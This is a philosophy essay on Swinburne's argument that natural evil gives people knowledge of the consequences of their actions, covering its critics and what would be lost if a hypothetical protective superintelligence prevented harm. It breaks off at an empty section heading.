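# Natural evil as a source of knowledge of consequences, and what is lost if AI prevents harm

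## What the argument is about

The argument from the need for knowledge is meant to explain why a good and all-powerful God might allow disease, accidents and other harm that nobody chose. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne (1998), in *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, argues that people can make a serious choice between helping and harming only if they know what their actions do, and that they learn this by observing natural processes that sometimes injure. He first published the argument in the late 1970s, and by 1984 David O'Connor, Eleonore Stump and Paul Moser had published criticisms of it. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of religion, but it depends on a claim about learning. That claim also bears on the newer question of how much people would still understand about danger if a very capable AI prevented most serious harm.

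In one of Swinburne's examples, people know that toadstools cause stomach pain because they have seen others eat them and then suffer. Once they know this, they can feed toadstools to an enemy, let a child go out gathering without warning them, or give the warning. In his view, nobody had these choices before people knew what toadstools do.

Suppose that something had made every one of those meals harmless. The same onlookers would have seen the diners finish their plates and feel fine. Experience would have given them good reason to think toadstools were safe to eat. A would-be poisoner would not have thought of using them, and a parent who let a child pick them would have done nothing wrong.

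The onlookers in the original case have inductive knowledge, which means they infer what will happen from what they have observed in similar cases. Most people who avoid toadstools have never seen a poisoning and rely on testimony, meaning what others have told them. Swinburne accepts that testimony is the usual source, and writes that his own belief that heroin kills rests on newspaper and television reports.

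### Natural and moral evil

Philosophers of religion use "evil" broadly, for anything from a toothache to a massacre. Swinburne prefers "bad" and uses "evil" only because the literature does. In his usage, moral evil is a bad state that humans cause by knowingly doing wrong, or allow through negligence. Natural evil is any bad state, including suffering, that humans neither cause deliberately nor allow through negligence, such as disease or an unforeseeable accident.

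The line between natural and moral evil depends on what people know. If I carelessly let my sick animal near you and you catch its disease, your illness is a moral evil on Swinburne's definition. If I do something harmful without believing it to be bad, the result counts as a natural evil. So a cook who serves toadstool stew without knowing it is harmful brings about a natural evil, but the same harm would be a moral evil if the cook had seen what toadstools do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* treats larger cases in the same way. A flood caused by human pollution is a natural evil if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, while many earthquake deaths are moral evils because city planners irresponsibly built on a fault. As knowledge of consequences spreads, more harm counts as moral rather than natural evil, and people deserve more of the credit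 for avoiding it.

The free-will defence is the claim that God allows evil because free choice between good and bad is worth the risk of its misuse. Its best-known modern version comes from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. As James Beebe explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil*, Plantinga holds that God can create free people but cannot also cause them always to do right, because they would then not be doing it freely. A world with free people and no wrongdoing is possible, but God cannot bring it about alone because it depends on what the people in it choose.

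The free-will reply is meant for evils such as murder and theft, and it doesn't explain earthquakes well. Mawson (2004), in *The possibility of a free-will defence for the problem of natural evil*, explains the problem most clearly. When suffering is a moral evil, a blameworthy agent stands between God's act of creation and the harm, so the blame may stop with that agent. Natural evil involves no such agent, so any blame falls on God. Beebe raises the same worry by asking how it would harm anyone's free will if God eliminated cancer tomorrow.

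Mawson also says that anyone who extends the free-will defence to natural evil must show that a world with real opportunities for wrongdoing and no natural evil is contradictory. Clearly, nobody would be free to murder if God blocked every murderous thought or turned each knife to jelly before it struck, but it is much harder to see why the freedom to murder should require that some people die in blameless accidents.

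Some philosophers have tried to explain natural evil by holding a free agent responsible for it. Plantinga suggested that disasters might be the work of malevolent supernatural beings, a hypothesis to which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* assigns an extremely low probability. *Omission Theodicy* (2025) makes the more modest proposal that free creatures could have prevented the harm and did not. This is compatible with the science of earthquakes and evolution, although some versions still require fallen angels who failed to prevent the harm.

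*Swinburne's response to the problem of evil* (Speaks 2006) quotes Swinburne as saying that the main role of natural evil is to make possible the kind of choice the free-will defence values, and that it should not be explained along the same lines as moral evil. Natural evil does this partly by giving people something to respond to, since a person in pain can bear it patiently or complain. It also does this by giving people knowledge, and the argument from the need for knowledge concerns only this second role.

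### A theodicy and a defence

A theodicy gives reasons a good and all-powerful God might have for allowing evil. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defence offers only a possible explanation, which may be wildly implausible, to answer people who think that God and evil cannot both exist. Plantinga's suggestion that demons might cause natural evil is enough for that purpose. A theodicy answers people who think that evil makes God's existence unlikely, so its explanation has to be plausible and, in particular, fit common sense and accepted science.

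Philosophers use "theodicy" and "defence" in different ways. Plantinga reserves "theodicy" for an account of God's actual reasons for allowing evil, which Swinburne does not claim to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the context of arguments about probability, describes a defence as an attempt to show that God probably has good reasons, without specifying them. The free-will defence is traditionally called a defence even when it forms part of a theodicy, as it does in Swinburne's work.

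Swinburne sets himself a fairly demanding standard. God may allow a bad state for the sake of some good, he says, only under four conditions:

- God has the right to allow it.
- Allowing it, or something equally bad, is the only morally permissible way to make the good possible.
- God does everything else he can to bring the good about.
- The expected value of allowing it is positive, which means that the possible results, each weighted by its probability, come out better than nothing on balance.

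In the toadstool case, the bad state is the first diners' pain, and the good is everybody else's later choice between poisoning, neglecting and warning others. A critic who says people could have learned about toadstools without anyone falling ill disputes the second condition. A critic who says using the diners this way is unfair, or that far more people have been hurt than the lesson needed, disputes the first or the last condition.

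Swinburne offers the argument as a theodicy, so it has to give a plausible account of human beings as they are, whereas in a defence he could stipulate any human psychology. Facts about how people learn and forget can therefore count for or against the argument.

### Three ways to prevent a poisoning

In this report, a protective AI is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that prevents most serious harm to people. It is hypothetical, and it differs from God in several important ways, including that it would arrive in a world where many injuries have already been recorded. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagined two such systems: a "benevolent dictator" that runs the world openly, and a "protector god" that looks after people but hides well enough that many of them doubt it exists.

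A protective AI could prevent harm in several ways, which leave different evidence behind. It could remove the danger. In Tegmark's dictatorship, sexually transmitted diseases no longer exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the possibility of extra laws of nature under which very harmful viruses destroy themselves. The AI could also leave the danger in place and stop the act that would set it off. Tegmark retells a Marshall Brain novel in which computers briefly disable the muscles of anyone about to commit a crime. A gentler version, also from the encyclopedia entry, is a conscience that makes people recoil at the last moment. Or the AI could allow the act and cancel the outcome. Mawson imagines boulders that turn to dust when they hit someone, and the machines in Tegmark's dictatorship repair human bodies with nanotechnology.

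People may or may not find out. Hidden prevention is prevention after which people cannot tell that harm was about to happen. After disclosed prevention, people are told what would have happened and why. With toadstools the combinations look like this:

| What the AI does | What an onlooker sees if the prevention is hidden | What disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the danger: it rids all toadstools of their poison | People eat toadstools and stay well | Toadstools used to cause stomach pain |
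| Stops the act: it diverts the diner before the first bite | Somehow nobody ever gets round to eating a toadstool | This meal would have caused stomach pain, and why |
| Cancels the outcome: it neutralises the poison in the diner's stomach | People eat toadstools and stay well | This meal was poisonous, and the AI made it safe |

An AI could prevent toadstool poisoning by removing the poison from toadstools or by neutralising it each time someone eats one. A person eating them would see no difference, and would come to believe on the same evidence that toadstools are harmless. If the AI has removed the poison, that belief stays true even if the AI is switched off. If it neutralises the poison at each meal, the belief is true only while the AI keeps working.

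Stopping the act instead cuts off feedback, the information people get about an action by observing its results. Nobody sees a toadstool eaten, so nobody gets evidence about whether toadstools are safe, and people keep whatever beliefs they had. They may still notice that the AI stopped them. If a diner's hand freezes over one kind of mushroom and never over another, and the diner knows that the AI steps in only against serious harm, the diner can work out that something bad was coming without being told what it was. This case therefore falls between hidden and disclosed prevention.

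The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an all-powerful being could have prevented many of the worst disasters without anyone detecting it, including the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people. If something had eased the strain on the fault behind it unnoticed, there would have been no wave to study. Swinburne observes that knowing where earthquakes strike lets people choose whether to build there. People who had never known an earthquake on that coast might build there in good faith, and if the protection later failed, their deaths would count as natural evil because nobody had been negligent.

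When an AI prevents a harm and discloses it, people learn of the danger through testimony. A diner told that lunch was poisonous has not seen anyone fall ill and must take the AI's word for it. Swinburne and his critics disagree about how far being told can substitute for seeing.

### Two questions

The toadstool example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether knowledge of consequences requires injuries at all, so that nobody could know what toadstools do unless someone had been hurt. The second is whether preventing injuries would destroy that knowledge.

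Whether people need harm to gain knowledge of consequences and whether they need it to keep that knowledge are separate questions, and the answers can differ. Perhaps God could have created people who were born knowing which mushrooms to avoid, so the knowledge does not strictly require injuries. Human beings are not born knowing it, though, and might still lose the knowledge before long if the illnesses stopped. Or perhaps somebody did have to fall ill before anyone could know. That illness has already happened and the result is in the field guides, so preventing the next thousand cases might not reduce anyone's understanding.

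Whether the knowledge requires injuries is mainly a conceptual question, because the God of the argument can do anything that involves no contradiction. A critic can refute the claim that injuries are strictly necessary without a survey or experiment, by describing a coherent world, however strange, in which people know the effects of their actions and nobody has been hurt. Swinburne can argue in reply that people in such a world don't really have knowledge, that their knowledge is of a poorer sort, or that having it deprives them of something else of value.

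Whether preventing harm would destroy the knowledge is partly an empirical question. Probability theory can settle how much a harmless meal of toadstools should change an onlooker's mind about them, given what the onlooker believes about the AI. But people do not always reason this way. They forget warnings, and they may come to treat a long run of good luck as proof of safety. Researchers can study how strong these tendencies are through experiments in which the danger is real but the harm never occurs, and by looking at patients, professions and communities already shielded from a harm their predecessors knew well.

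## Swinburne's argument, step by step

### The early version

Swinburne first set out the argument in an article called "Natural Evil" (1978) and developed it in the first edition of *The Existence of God* (1979). In outline it went like this:

1. It is good for people to have a real choice between causing serious harm, allowing it through negligence, and preventing it.
2. Nobody has that choice without knowing which actions lead to harm.
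3. Unless God supplies it directly, people's knowledge of the future is inductive.
4. For every kind of harm that people knowingly inflict, somebody was the first to do it, and that person cannot have learned how from an earlier deliberate case.
5. So the first person must have learned from harm that nobody inflicted knowingly, which is natural evil.
6. God could tell people what their actions will do, but he would then be too close for them to have a real choice of destiny.
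7. So if God is to give people both the knowledge and the choice, there must be natural evil.

The claim about serious harm comes from Swinburne's free-will defence. *Evil and the Disconfirmation of Theism* quotes a passage in which he says that God must give people the power to become heroin addicts and drop atom bombs, not merely to bruise each other. A God who set much tighter limits would be like an overprotective parent. People also need to know about harms as serious as those they can choose, because people who had never seen anything worse than a bruise would have little idea what they were choosing when they dropped a bomb.

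In a passage quoted in Brian Davies's *The Problem of Evil* (1992), Swinburne says there must be serious natural evils if people are to have this choice and if all knowledge of the future comes from patterns of similar past events. An all-powerful God could presumably make the second condition false, so the argument needs a separate step about God telling people things.

Swinburne's main example is that there must have been a first murder by cyanide poisoning. The murderer knew that cyanide kills, but he can't have learned this by watching an earlier poisoner, because there hadn't been one. So he must have seen or heard that someone had taken cyanide by accident and died. In the passage, which Mawson quotes, Swinburne says the same of the first murder of any kind and the first deliberate humiliation. He also applies the argument to well-meaning people, since someone who locks cyanide away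 from a child needs the same knowledge as the poisoner.

In the much revised second edition of *The Existence of God* (2004), Swinburne argues that even if the first poisoner worked out what cyanide does from the effects of similar chemicals, somebody must have taken one of those chemicals by accident.

This regress requires an accidental death only before the first cyanide murder, since later poisoners can learn from earlier murders. To explain why there should be many accidents, Swinburne adds that sure knowledge takes many cases, because a single death after taking cyanide might have had some other cause. If nobody has been inflicting a particular harm lately, many of those cases have to be recent natural ones.

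The regress also applies only to people who know what their actions will cause. Someone who tries one unfamiliar powder after another in a rival's drink, hoping that one will kill, doesn't know which will work until one does. Mawson thinks a first poisoner could begin that way.

Davies reports Swinburne's early answer to the remaining possibility, that God could simply tell people which substances are poisonous. If God gave spoken guidance, he would be "far too close". Nobody could doubt his existence, everyone would feel forced to act as he wished, and people could not choose to acquire knowledge for themselves. *Swinburne's Argument from Religious Experience* (Gale, 1994) quotes a related remark from *The Existence of God*, that human freedom would be "vastly curtailed" if God's existence, justice and intentions became evident to everyone.

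Swinburne objects here that people who learned from what God told them would also learn that God exists, though he does not deny that they could learn this way. His objection therefore does not apply to knowledge that God gives people without speaking to them, such as knowledge they are born with.

### What changed in 1998

According to Oxford University Press' *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil Essay Questions*, Stump objected that Swinburne falsely assumes people can learn the consequences of their actions only by induction from experience, when God could provide this knowledge. In a footnote to chapter 10 of *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, Swinburne says he has amended the argument considerably in light of the work of its three early critics, Stump, O'Connor and Moser. He previously said that people need natural evil to know the consequences of their actions. He now says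 they need it to have very well-justified knowledge of those consequences, to learn from experience, and to choose whether to seek new knowledge.

This is a substantial retreat. It also means a critic can no longer refute the argument just by describing a world in which people know what cyanide does, nobody has ever taken any, and God is not too obvious. The critic must also show either that people in that world have excellent grounds for their beliefs or that excellent grounds aren't worth having, and must address learning and inquiry.

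Swinburne now concedes that people could be born with moral concepts and a full grasp of basic moral truths. They could know that it is wrong to torture someone into accepting a creed even if nobody had ever done it, much as someone who had never seen a coloured object might know that nothing can be red and green all over. His argument is only about knowledge of facts. Someone who knows that it is wrong to give money to beggars who will spend it on lethal drugs still needs to find out whether a particular beggar will do so.

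He also concedes that God could implant factual beliefs. Someone wondering how to hurt an acquaintance might suddenly feel sure that kicking him or gossiping about his youth would do it. Someone sailing round the world might have the right belief at every turn, including the belief that pulling the sail in further carries a 30 per cent risk of capsizing. Swinburne says that such beliefs might barely count as knowledge. In the 2004 edition he calls them "basic", meaning that people hold them without inferring them from anything else, and he holds that any basic belief is probably true unless there is evidence against it.

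Swinburne objects that the justification would be weak. He compares two people who believe that hydrogen will explode if they set light to it. One was born with the belief and can say nothing more in its favour. The other has watched hydrogen explode many times. Those explosions fairly directly caused the second person's beliefs about them, and together these beliefs support the prediction.

In an intermediate case, people notice that their inborn beliefs keep coming true and start to trust them for that reason. Swinburne accepts that this would help, but thinks people would still doubt beliefs of an untested kind. In a world where nobody had ever been hurt, the beliefs that had come true would all concern good effects, so a person would have less reason to rely on an inborn belief about a bad one.

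Swinburne suspects that mental states that owed nothing to experience, argument or correction would be more like "instincts or hunches" than beliefs. If so, people need natural evil even more than he claims in his official argument. But he does not rest that argument on this suspicion, so a critic who rejects the suspicion still has to answer the argument.

### Why observed harm gives the best grounds

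Swinburne thinks that a prediction is better justified the closer it is to experience. His example in the 2004 edition is whether someone can drive safely after eight double whiskies. The surest way to know, and also the most dangerous, is to have drunk that much many times and seen what happened. Watching other drinkers is less sure, because people tend to suspect that they have more willpower than others or drive better. It is less sure still if the others were tired, drank faster or were drinking beer. A complicated inference from only remotely similar events is the least sure.

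The same standard applies to heroin. The best evidence that frequent large doses kill is many recent cases, in varied conditions, of people taking such doses and dying. A pattern that holds in varied conditions is less likely to be a coincidence. Older cases are weaker evidence because witnesses may have recorded them wrongly, or some relevant condition may have changed since. A chemical theory that correctly predicted the effects of similar drugs on animals would give some reason to avoid heroin, but Swinburne thinks it would be a much weaker one.

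His other medical examples show what people can do with such knowledge. Observers learned what rabies does by seeing people suffer after bites from rabid animals. Governments can therefore control the entry of pets, or neglect to, and a malicious person can spread the disease. The cause of asbestosis was harder to trace because people died of it thirty years after contact with blue asbestos. Establishing the connection took a laborious study of records, and Swinburne counts the decision to do such work as one of the choices that natural evil makes possible.

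Swinburne prefers recent cases because he thinks evidence gets weaker with age, and his claim that natural evil has to continue depends on this. If old records were as good as new observations, a limited number of early deaths would be enough, and God could prevent the rest without any loss of knowledge. The asbestos example fits this view rather badly, because the exposure is decades old by the time the deaths occur, yet people still regard the link between them as well established.

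Swinburne thinks that no theory, however good, could predict pain from harmless data alone. In his view, sensations are so unlike other events that the only reason to expect pain rather than pleasure from stimulating a nerve is that stimulating it has caused pain before. Any prediction of pain must therefore rest on some observed pain. He adds that people know best what a burn feels like if they have had one, although they can learn quite a lot from watching somebody else's reaction.

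People can pass this knowledge on through testimony, but a belief acquired from others is knowledge only if somebody at the start of the chain knew it in another way. Humanity as a whole therefore cannot get all its knowledge from testimony, even though an individual can get almost all of it that way. Each link in the chain also adds a chance of lying or exaggeration, and people who had the experience may lack the words to describe it.

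Swinburne also defends people who give more weight to experience than to warnings. Householders are more likely to guard against burglary after a burglary next door than after the police tell them about burglaries in the next village. He thinks this is reasonable, because the police may be exaggerating and the next village may be different. Householders would be irrational only if they ignored the police completely.

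God could apparently avoid all this by faking the evidence. Suppose that nobody had ever taken heroin, but many observers sincerely reported seeing people take it and die. Everyone would then have strong grounds for a true belief about heroin, without anyone having died from it. Swinburne rules this out with the principle that God does not systematically deceive people, which he calls the Principle of Honesty. This is a moral limit on what God may do. It doesn't rule out learning from convincing reports of deaths that never happened, as people do in the example.

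Swinburne thinks people need grounds as good as these partly because doubt gives them an excuse. "The less certain the effects, the less serious the choice," he wrote in 1998. If it is doubtful whether smoking causes cancer, smoking is less obviously a bad thing to do.

The 2004 edition makes this harder to accept. In it, Swinburne says that moral decisions under uncertainty are the hard ones, because people can so easily persuade themselves that no harm will follow. A smoker may not get cancer, and a small gift to Oxfam may not keep anyone alive. Someone who does the right thing knowing that it may achieve nothing shows true dedication to the good. On this account, doubt makes a choice a better test of character, and it is good that people often face such doubt.

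The two claims are compatible if what matters is being able to start in doubt and then reduce it, which is roughly what Swinburne says. But then the opportunity to inquire matters more, and certainty itself less, than the 1998 chapter suggests.

Inborn knowledge would remove inquiry more completely than any other good. "Knowledge would be ours unchosen," Swinburne writes. People born knowing the consequences of all their actions would already know the result of every experiment. They could still compare theories for simplicity, but only theories that made the same predictions, so the comparison would matter very little. Nobody could choose whether to investigate a disease, and there would be no discoveries to share or withhold. Swinburne regards rational inquiry as a great good in itself, "worth paying a considerable price" for.

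The point applies to inquiry into what causes suffering, where Swinburne again relies on his claim that evidence about pain has to include cases of pain. Much other inquiry, such as astronomy, does not require anyone to be hurt.

### Processes, intentions and an evident God

The argument so far does not rule out God answering people's questions when they ask. In the 1998 version, Swinburne deals with that possibility by dividing all knowledge of the future into knowledge of what natural processes will bring about and knowledge of what agents will bring about intentionally. For example, the belief that cyanide in a drink will kill the drinker is about a natural process, while the belief that a friend will visit today because she promised to is about an intention. Some predictions combine the two.

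The effects of a person's own actions also follow either because nature works that way or because another agent, who in this case would be God, sees the action and produces them. To learn what an action will do, people therefore have to learn about natural processes or about that agent's intentions.

Swinburne imagines a world in which people can learn the consequences of their actions by asking. Someone asks how he could kill John, and a screen displays the answer that John will die if he shoots him. Nobody had to die for him to learn how to commit murder. But he must also suppose that the being who answers makes the answers true, and therefore controls what happens to him and to everyone he affects.

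Swinburne then argues that people would have to regard this being as God. Its power over events would seem absolute, at least locally, and so would its knowledge of what was going to happen. The simplest hypothesis would be that it is knowledgeable and free in other respects too. It would then know what is good and have no temptations to distract it, so it would be perfectly good. All this would be evident to people in everything they did, rather than merely likely.

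In chapter 11 of the 1998 book, Swinburne explains why this would remove the choice between good and bad. He thinks people have a serious choice of this kind only when they are tempted, meaning that on balance they want to do the wrong thing and have to resist. He also thinks that decent people want good people to like them, especially those they depend on, and want a good future for themselves. If someone was certain that a perfectly good God was watching, and thought that bad people would probably not have a good afterlife, both desires would incline them to behave well. Unless the temptation to do wrong was unusually strong, these desires would outweigh it, and the person would do the right thing without having to resist anything.

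Swinburne draws a comparison with a child in a nursery who would like to hit his brother. If the child knows that his mother is looking in at the door, and badly wants her approval, he will not do it. If he is unsure whether she is there, he might, because the satisfaction is certain and her disapproval is only possible.

On this account, the child's desires determine what he does, and his knowledge matters because of them. A child who hated his brother enough, or cared little about his mother's opinion, would still have a choice with her standing there. God could likewise appear openly and preserve people's freedom by making them more malicious or less interested in his approval, but Swinburne thinks that would be a worse world. He calls the situation a "logical straitjacket" because even God cannot give people good desires, a clear awareness of him and a serious choice between right and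 wrong all at once.

Natural processes avoid the difficulty because people can learn from them without having to believe that anyone is watching. In a passage Speaks quotes, Swinburne says that only natural processes teach people the effects of their actions "without inhibiting their freedom".

Gale thinks Swinburne is wrong about which choice has to be free. He argues that people freely choose whether to adopt a religious way of life, and that they can decline even when they believe in God. He mentions Bertrand Russell, who once accepted a supposed proof of God's existence and, according to Gale, could do so with no inclination to live religiously. This is a fair objection to the idea that belief alone compels obedience. It is weaker against the 1998 account, in which a person also needs the right desires and a vivid awareness of God, which Russell's proof need not have given him.

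Many believers do wrong, which is a more awkward case for the argument. Swinburne answers that someone with a moderately strong belief in God can still give in to temptation when the choice is quick and the wrong is not too obvious. He suspects that St Paul, who complained of doing the evil he did not want to do, was in this position. The answer would fail if people who were quite certain that God exists often did serious wrong after thinking it over.

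Regular rescue could also affect people's choices, even if nobody ever heard God speak. In the 2004 edition, Swinburne considers a world in which fire hurts only those who can escape from it. People would learn that it mattered much less whether they pulled out those who couldn't escape. Similarly, if God normally helped the helpless whenever nobody else did, people would rationally stop taking the trouble to help, because they would know that more powerful help was always available.

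Patrick Richmond, who reviewed the 1998 book, found the argument novel and constructive but suspected that it was too subtle and involved to convince sceptics. It is involved partly because Swinburne needs different reasons to exclude different sources of knowledge. The claim that God would be too evident counts against spoken guidance, but not against inborn beliefs, which people might have without knowing where they came from. His only arguments against inborn beliefs are the claims about weak justification and the value of inquiry.

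### Animal suffering

Animals suffered long before there were people, and Swinburne does not think animals have free will, so the free choices central to his account of human suffering cannot explain theirs. He does think the higher animals acquire knowledge by a simple form of induction, and that it is good for them to do so. When a fire traps a fawn in a thicket, other deer learn to keep away and to protect their own young. If gazelles had never been mauled or seen a tiger maul another gazelle, they would reasonably take being chased for a game.

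Animals cannot be warned in words, so they have fewer alternatives to observation than people do, the main one being instinct. Swinburne grants that animals avoid many dangers instinctively, but he does not count this as acting on well-justified knowledge. He places more value on actions such as a cat testing a branch before putting its full weight on it.

The philosopher William Rowe had used a fawn's suffering in a forest fire as an example of apparently pointless evil, and Swinburne says in a footnote that he chose the fawn because it was so common in the literature. His explanation works best if another deer is watching. If a fawn burns unseen, no deer learns from it, and Swinburne can say at most that people who later find out that such things happen have learned something.

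People do learn from animals. They have discovered that tigers were nearby from what happened to sheep, and have kept out of bogs after seeing cows sink into them. This evidence is weaker than evidence from human cases because animals differ from people, but for some questions there is little other evidence. Human history is too short to show the very long-term effects of a change in climate. The Earth's magnetic field reverses every few hundred thousand years, and the main evidence of what a reversal does to living things is in the fossil record. Swinburne says something similar about genetic engineering, where the surest guide to what a mutation may do is the history of mutations in animals, including the harmful ones.

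Swinburne also draws a more general lesson from evolution. Suppose that animals had first appeared at the same time as human beings, in 4004 BC, say, and had only ever been in danger when a person was there to save them. People would have had good evidence that whenever an animal suffers, someone present could have prevented it. They would have dismissed the idea that their actions could cause suffering centuries later that nobody could stop, and Swinburne thinks they would have been right to do so. Their beliefs would have been reasonable given the evidence, but the evidence would have been misleading because someone had always been able to help.

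As support, he points out that hardly anybody considered such long-term effects before the nineteenth century, when people learned about evolution. This is suggestive at best, because industry was also growing fast then, and its damage could have given people the same idea.

### Which premises are open to test

Some of Swinburne's premises are true or false regardless of what people are like. Others depend on human psychology, animal behaviour or how quickly the world changes, and a few are moral judgements.

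| Premise | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The first person to inflict a harm knowingly cannot have learned from an earlier deliberate case | Conceptual | Logic alone |
| People are not born knowing what their actions do | Empirical | What infants know before they have had relevant experience |
| Many varied observations justify a prediction better than an inborn belief does | Conceptual | Theories of knowledge and probability |
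| Recent observations are better evidence than old records | Partly empirical | How fast conditions change and how accurate the records are |
| Doubt about effects makes a choice less serious | Partly moral, partly empirical | Whether people use uncertainty as an excuse |
| An evident God would leave no serious choice between good and bad | Partly conceptual, partly empirical | How strong people's desires are, and how firm believers behave |
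| Animals learn to avoid dangers by seeing others suffer | Empirical | Observation of animals |
| Learning and inquiry are worth the harm they require | Moral | Argument about what is valuable |

The premise about inborn beliefs depends on what knowledge is. Swinburne uses the word in an internalist sense, which requires people to have access to the grounds for what they know. Externalists think a belief can count as knowledge if it arose in the right way, whether or not the person can tell that it did. Mawson points out that if God gave people an inborn belief about cyanide because it was true, some externalists would count it as knowledge. No experiment could settle that disagreement, but Mawson follows the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke in treating whether humans actually have inborn ideas as an empirical question.

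Evidence may bear on only one part of a mixed premise. Swinburne's remarks about burglary claim both that people take more precautions after a burglary next door than after a police warning, and that they are right to. Researchers could confirm the first claim, about behaviour, without supporting or undermining the second, about rationality. They might also find that people respond to nearby burglaries far more strongly than the evidence justifies, or that a well-designed warning works just as well as a burglary next door. If such a warning does work as well, people could get much of the practical benefit of seeing harm without anyone having to suffer it again.

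## Objections that the knowledge could be had without harm

In the early version of his argument, Swinburne considered only one way God could inform people about danger without anyone getting hurt, which was to tell them out loud. Critics replied that God could also send dreams or give people inborn beliefs, and that scientists could identify a poison in the laboratory before anyone swallowed it. Mawson later added the case of a poisoner who learns by trial and error. These proposals attack different premises, and Swinburne answers some much better than others.

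### Dreams and inborn beliefs

In *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil*, Stump (1983) objects to Swinburne's explanation of natural evil on the grounds that God could supply the knowledge himself, so natural evils are not logically necessary for it. She accepts that the free-will defence shows God and evil to be logically compatible, but thinks that diseases, birth defects, earthquakes and droughts still need a plausible explanation. Oxford University Press's *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil Multiple-Choice Quiz* (2024) asks how, according to Stump, people could learn about the bad effects of asbestos, and offers four answers: a dream from God, past experience, scientific testing, and all of these.

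Swinburne holds that people learn the consequences of their actions from past experience, so an objector needs another source of that knowledge, such as dreams or testing. Suppose that nobody has ever had asbestosis, and a builder dreams that men who breathe in blue asbestos dust will struggle for breath thirty years later. If he wakes up believing it, he can wear a mask, or give the dusty jobs to a workmate he dislikes. He has the kind of choice that Swinburne values, although nobody has fallen ill, and nothing in the dream shows who sent it. *Evil and the Disconfirmation of Theism* makes the same point about inborn ideas and flashes of insight. People would regard these as basic facts about their own minds and would have no compelling reason to trace them to God.

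But a single dream is very poor evidence, and the builder would be sensible to ignore it. Dreams would be good evidence only if some recognisable kind of dream regularly came true. People who noticed this would want to know why, and they would find it hard to explain how a sleeping builder could learn accurate details about a disease that nobody had ever had. The more reliable the dreams were, the more reason people would have to think that somebody was sending them.

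This is a real difficulty for Stump's suggestion, but Swinburne's other arguments make it less serious. In *The Existence of God*, Swinburne argues that human awareness of right and wrong is evidence for God, because there is no particular reason to expect it in a universe without God. He does not think this evidence makes God's existence so obvious that nobody can be tempted. Most people take their moral awareness for granted, or suppose that it evolved. They might well treat warning dreams the same way, especially if everyone had always had them, just as people relied on their memories for thousands of years without knowing how memory works.

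Swinburne now argues that God's existence would be too evident only if God openly told people about consequences, not if the beliefs simply appeared in their minds. The critics were therefore right that a dream need not reveal who sent it.

*Evil and the Disconfirmation of Theism* adds that God would need to inform only a few people. He could choose some who would do harm if they knew how, give them the idea that cyanide kills, and let them act on it. After several murders, everyone else could learn about cyanide by ordinary induction. People would still die, but their deaths would be moral evils, which the free-will defence already covers.

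This proposal assumes that God knows in advance who will do wrong, and Swinburne denies that God necessarily knows what free people will do. But God could do without this foreknowledge by giving the idea to more people than necessary, as long as some of them were likely to act on it. On Swinburne's account, God allows people to swallow cyanide by accident partly so that people can learn this method of killing. That weakens the objection that it would be worse to give a potential murderer the method directly.

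### A warning voice

O'Connor (1983), in *Swinburne on Natural Evil*, considers a voice that warns people whenever they are in danger or contemplating evil. He remarks in a footnote that hearing the voice would not make people know, or even believe, that it was God's, but he calls this a minor point and goes on to assume that they do recognise it. *Evil and the Disconfirmation of Theism* suggests that people would be more likely to attribute the voice to a demon if it told them how to do terrible things.

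The remark matters more against the 1998 version of the argument, in which Swinburne argues that anyone who learned from a screen how to kill John would have to believe that whoever was answering made the answer true, and so controlled everybody's life.

It does not follow that the informant controls what happens, since its answer could simply report how bullets affect bodies. A doctor who tells a patient that cyanide kills does not make cyanide kill, and the patient can believe her without thinking that she runs the universe. An unseen informant who was always right about poisons would seem to know a great deal of chemistry. Its record would not show that it controlled events or that it was good, particularly if it helped murderers as readily as anyone else. Swinburne infers the informant's perfect goodness partly from its apparent control over events, so without evidence of control he loses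 that inference too.

Swinburne could reply that a voice with unlimited knowledge of nature would be strange enough to make people think of God. It probably would, but many people already think there is a God and are still tempted to do wrong. His argument works only if the voice would make people much surer of God's existence than these believers are.

O'Connor also considers the case in which people do know that God is speaking. *Evil and the Disconfirmation of Theism* explains Swinburne's early worry that people would then behave well out of prudence, to avoid punishment. O'Connor answers that self-interest is a legitimate moral consideration, so a person who decides not to poison a rival because she expects to be punished has still made a moral choice. He adds that other people would continue to choose good for somebody else's sake, and he sees no reason to think that their motives would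 all become selfish.

This is a good answer to the worry about prudence, but it does not address Swinburne's 1998 claim that people who were certain of God and had ordinary good desires would usually have no temptation left to resist. O'Connor's altruists do not count against this claim, because someone who is glad to help is not resisting temptation either.

The historical examples in *Evil and the Disconfirmation of Theism* have similar problems. The paper offers St Francis as evidence that someone certain of God can be truly virtuous. Swinburne can agree that Francis was virtuous but ask whether he was seriously tempted to be otherwise. The paper also offers Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor, as evidence that such certainty does not prevent gross evil. But Torquemada presumably thought that persecuting heretics was right, in which case he was not giving in to a temptation to do wrong.

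A better counterexample would be someone who is certain that God is watching, knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway. Mawson explains why supporters of the free-will defence cannot easily rule this out. He imagines a driver who is thinking of running a red light. She seems less free to do it with a policeman in the passenger seat, and still less free if the Bishop of Oxford and Richard Swinburne are in the car too. It is natural to conclude that if God were in the car, she would not be free to do it at all.

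But supporters of the free-will defence are usually libertarians, who believe that only the agent can fully determine a free choice. On that view, the driver's beliefs and desires cannot guarantee that she will stop, so she might be certain of God and still drive through. Mawson accepts that this would be irrational, but points out that libertarians think an irrational act can still be free.

An evident God would therefore make wrongdoing rare but not impossible. That may be enough to support Swinburne's argument, because he wants people to feel strongly drawn towards the wrong choice, not just to have a remote chance of making it. How rare it would be depends on how strong people's desires are. Neither he nor these critics offer much evidence about this beyond examples.

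The need for knowledge does not depend on libertarian freedom. Even if God determined all of someone's choices, that person would presumably be responsible for using cyanide only if they knew what it does. *Free Will Theodicies for Theological Determinists* therefore treats Swinburne's account of natural evil as a promising starting point for believers who think that God determines everything.

### Science without victims

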